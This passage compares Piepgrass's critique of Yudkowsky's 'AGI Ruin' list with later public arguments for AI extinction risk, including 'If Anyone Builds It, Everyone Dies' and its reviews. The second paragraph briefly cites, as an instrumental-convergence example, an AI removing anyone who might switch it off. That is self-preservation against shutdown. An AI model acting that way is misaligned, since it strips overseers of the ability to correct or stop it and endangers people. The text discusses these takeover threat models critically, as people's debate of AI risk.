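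Piepgrass's criticism of the completeness of *AGI Ruin* is fair if they wanted an introduction. Yudkowsky opens by calling it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and assumes that readers already know the basics. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, whose author shares Yudkowsky's conclusion, also concedes that the list is long and concentrates on unsolved technical problems, and offers ten simpler points instead. Zvi Mowshowitz published a commentary, *On AGI Ruin*, within days of the list's publication and called the list the "definitive list of Eliezer Rants" on the subject.

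A commenter on LessWrong made the more specific criticism that the list repeatedly mentions that an AI will kill people but never directly argues that it would try to. Another reader, who had just learned of instrumental convergence, replied that removing anyone who might switch the AI off was one of the first examples that came to mind, so Yudkowsky could reasonably take it for granted. That reply is sensible for an expert audience, but it supports Piepgrass's decision to write something else for the public. It doesn't settle whether the list is unconvincing to people who know the basics, and Piepgrass's answer on the EA Forum did not say which of the list's points fail.

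Piepgrass's own argument is close to the fourth point, in which Yudkowsky wrote that suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so if the leading developer refrained from building AGI, weaker ones would become able to build it later. He wrote that within two years of the leader gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Both men worried about cheap intelligence and many builders, although Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about surviving the first AGI.

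Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later tried to make the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is much closer to what Piepgrass had asked for, though reviewers disagreed about how well it succeeded. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called it deeply flawed and rejected the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments should be more concerned. The journalist Timothy Lee doubts its central arguments but thought it was surprisingly well written.

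The book also takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI might need little computing power. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring. Developers were already using tens of thousands to train leading models. A limit that low makes sense mainly if better algorithms could one day make a handful of chips dangerous.

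The book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI, whereas Piepgrass has not predicted a particular outcome. They wrote on the EA Forum that effective altruists need detailed models of how AI will change the world, because someone working in global health can't be expected to produce one alone. They thought many of the effects, especially in the near term, were probably fairly predictable. Beyond that, they saw an "extremely broad range of outcomes", from human extinction through various dystopias to utopia, or a utopia in name only.
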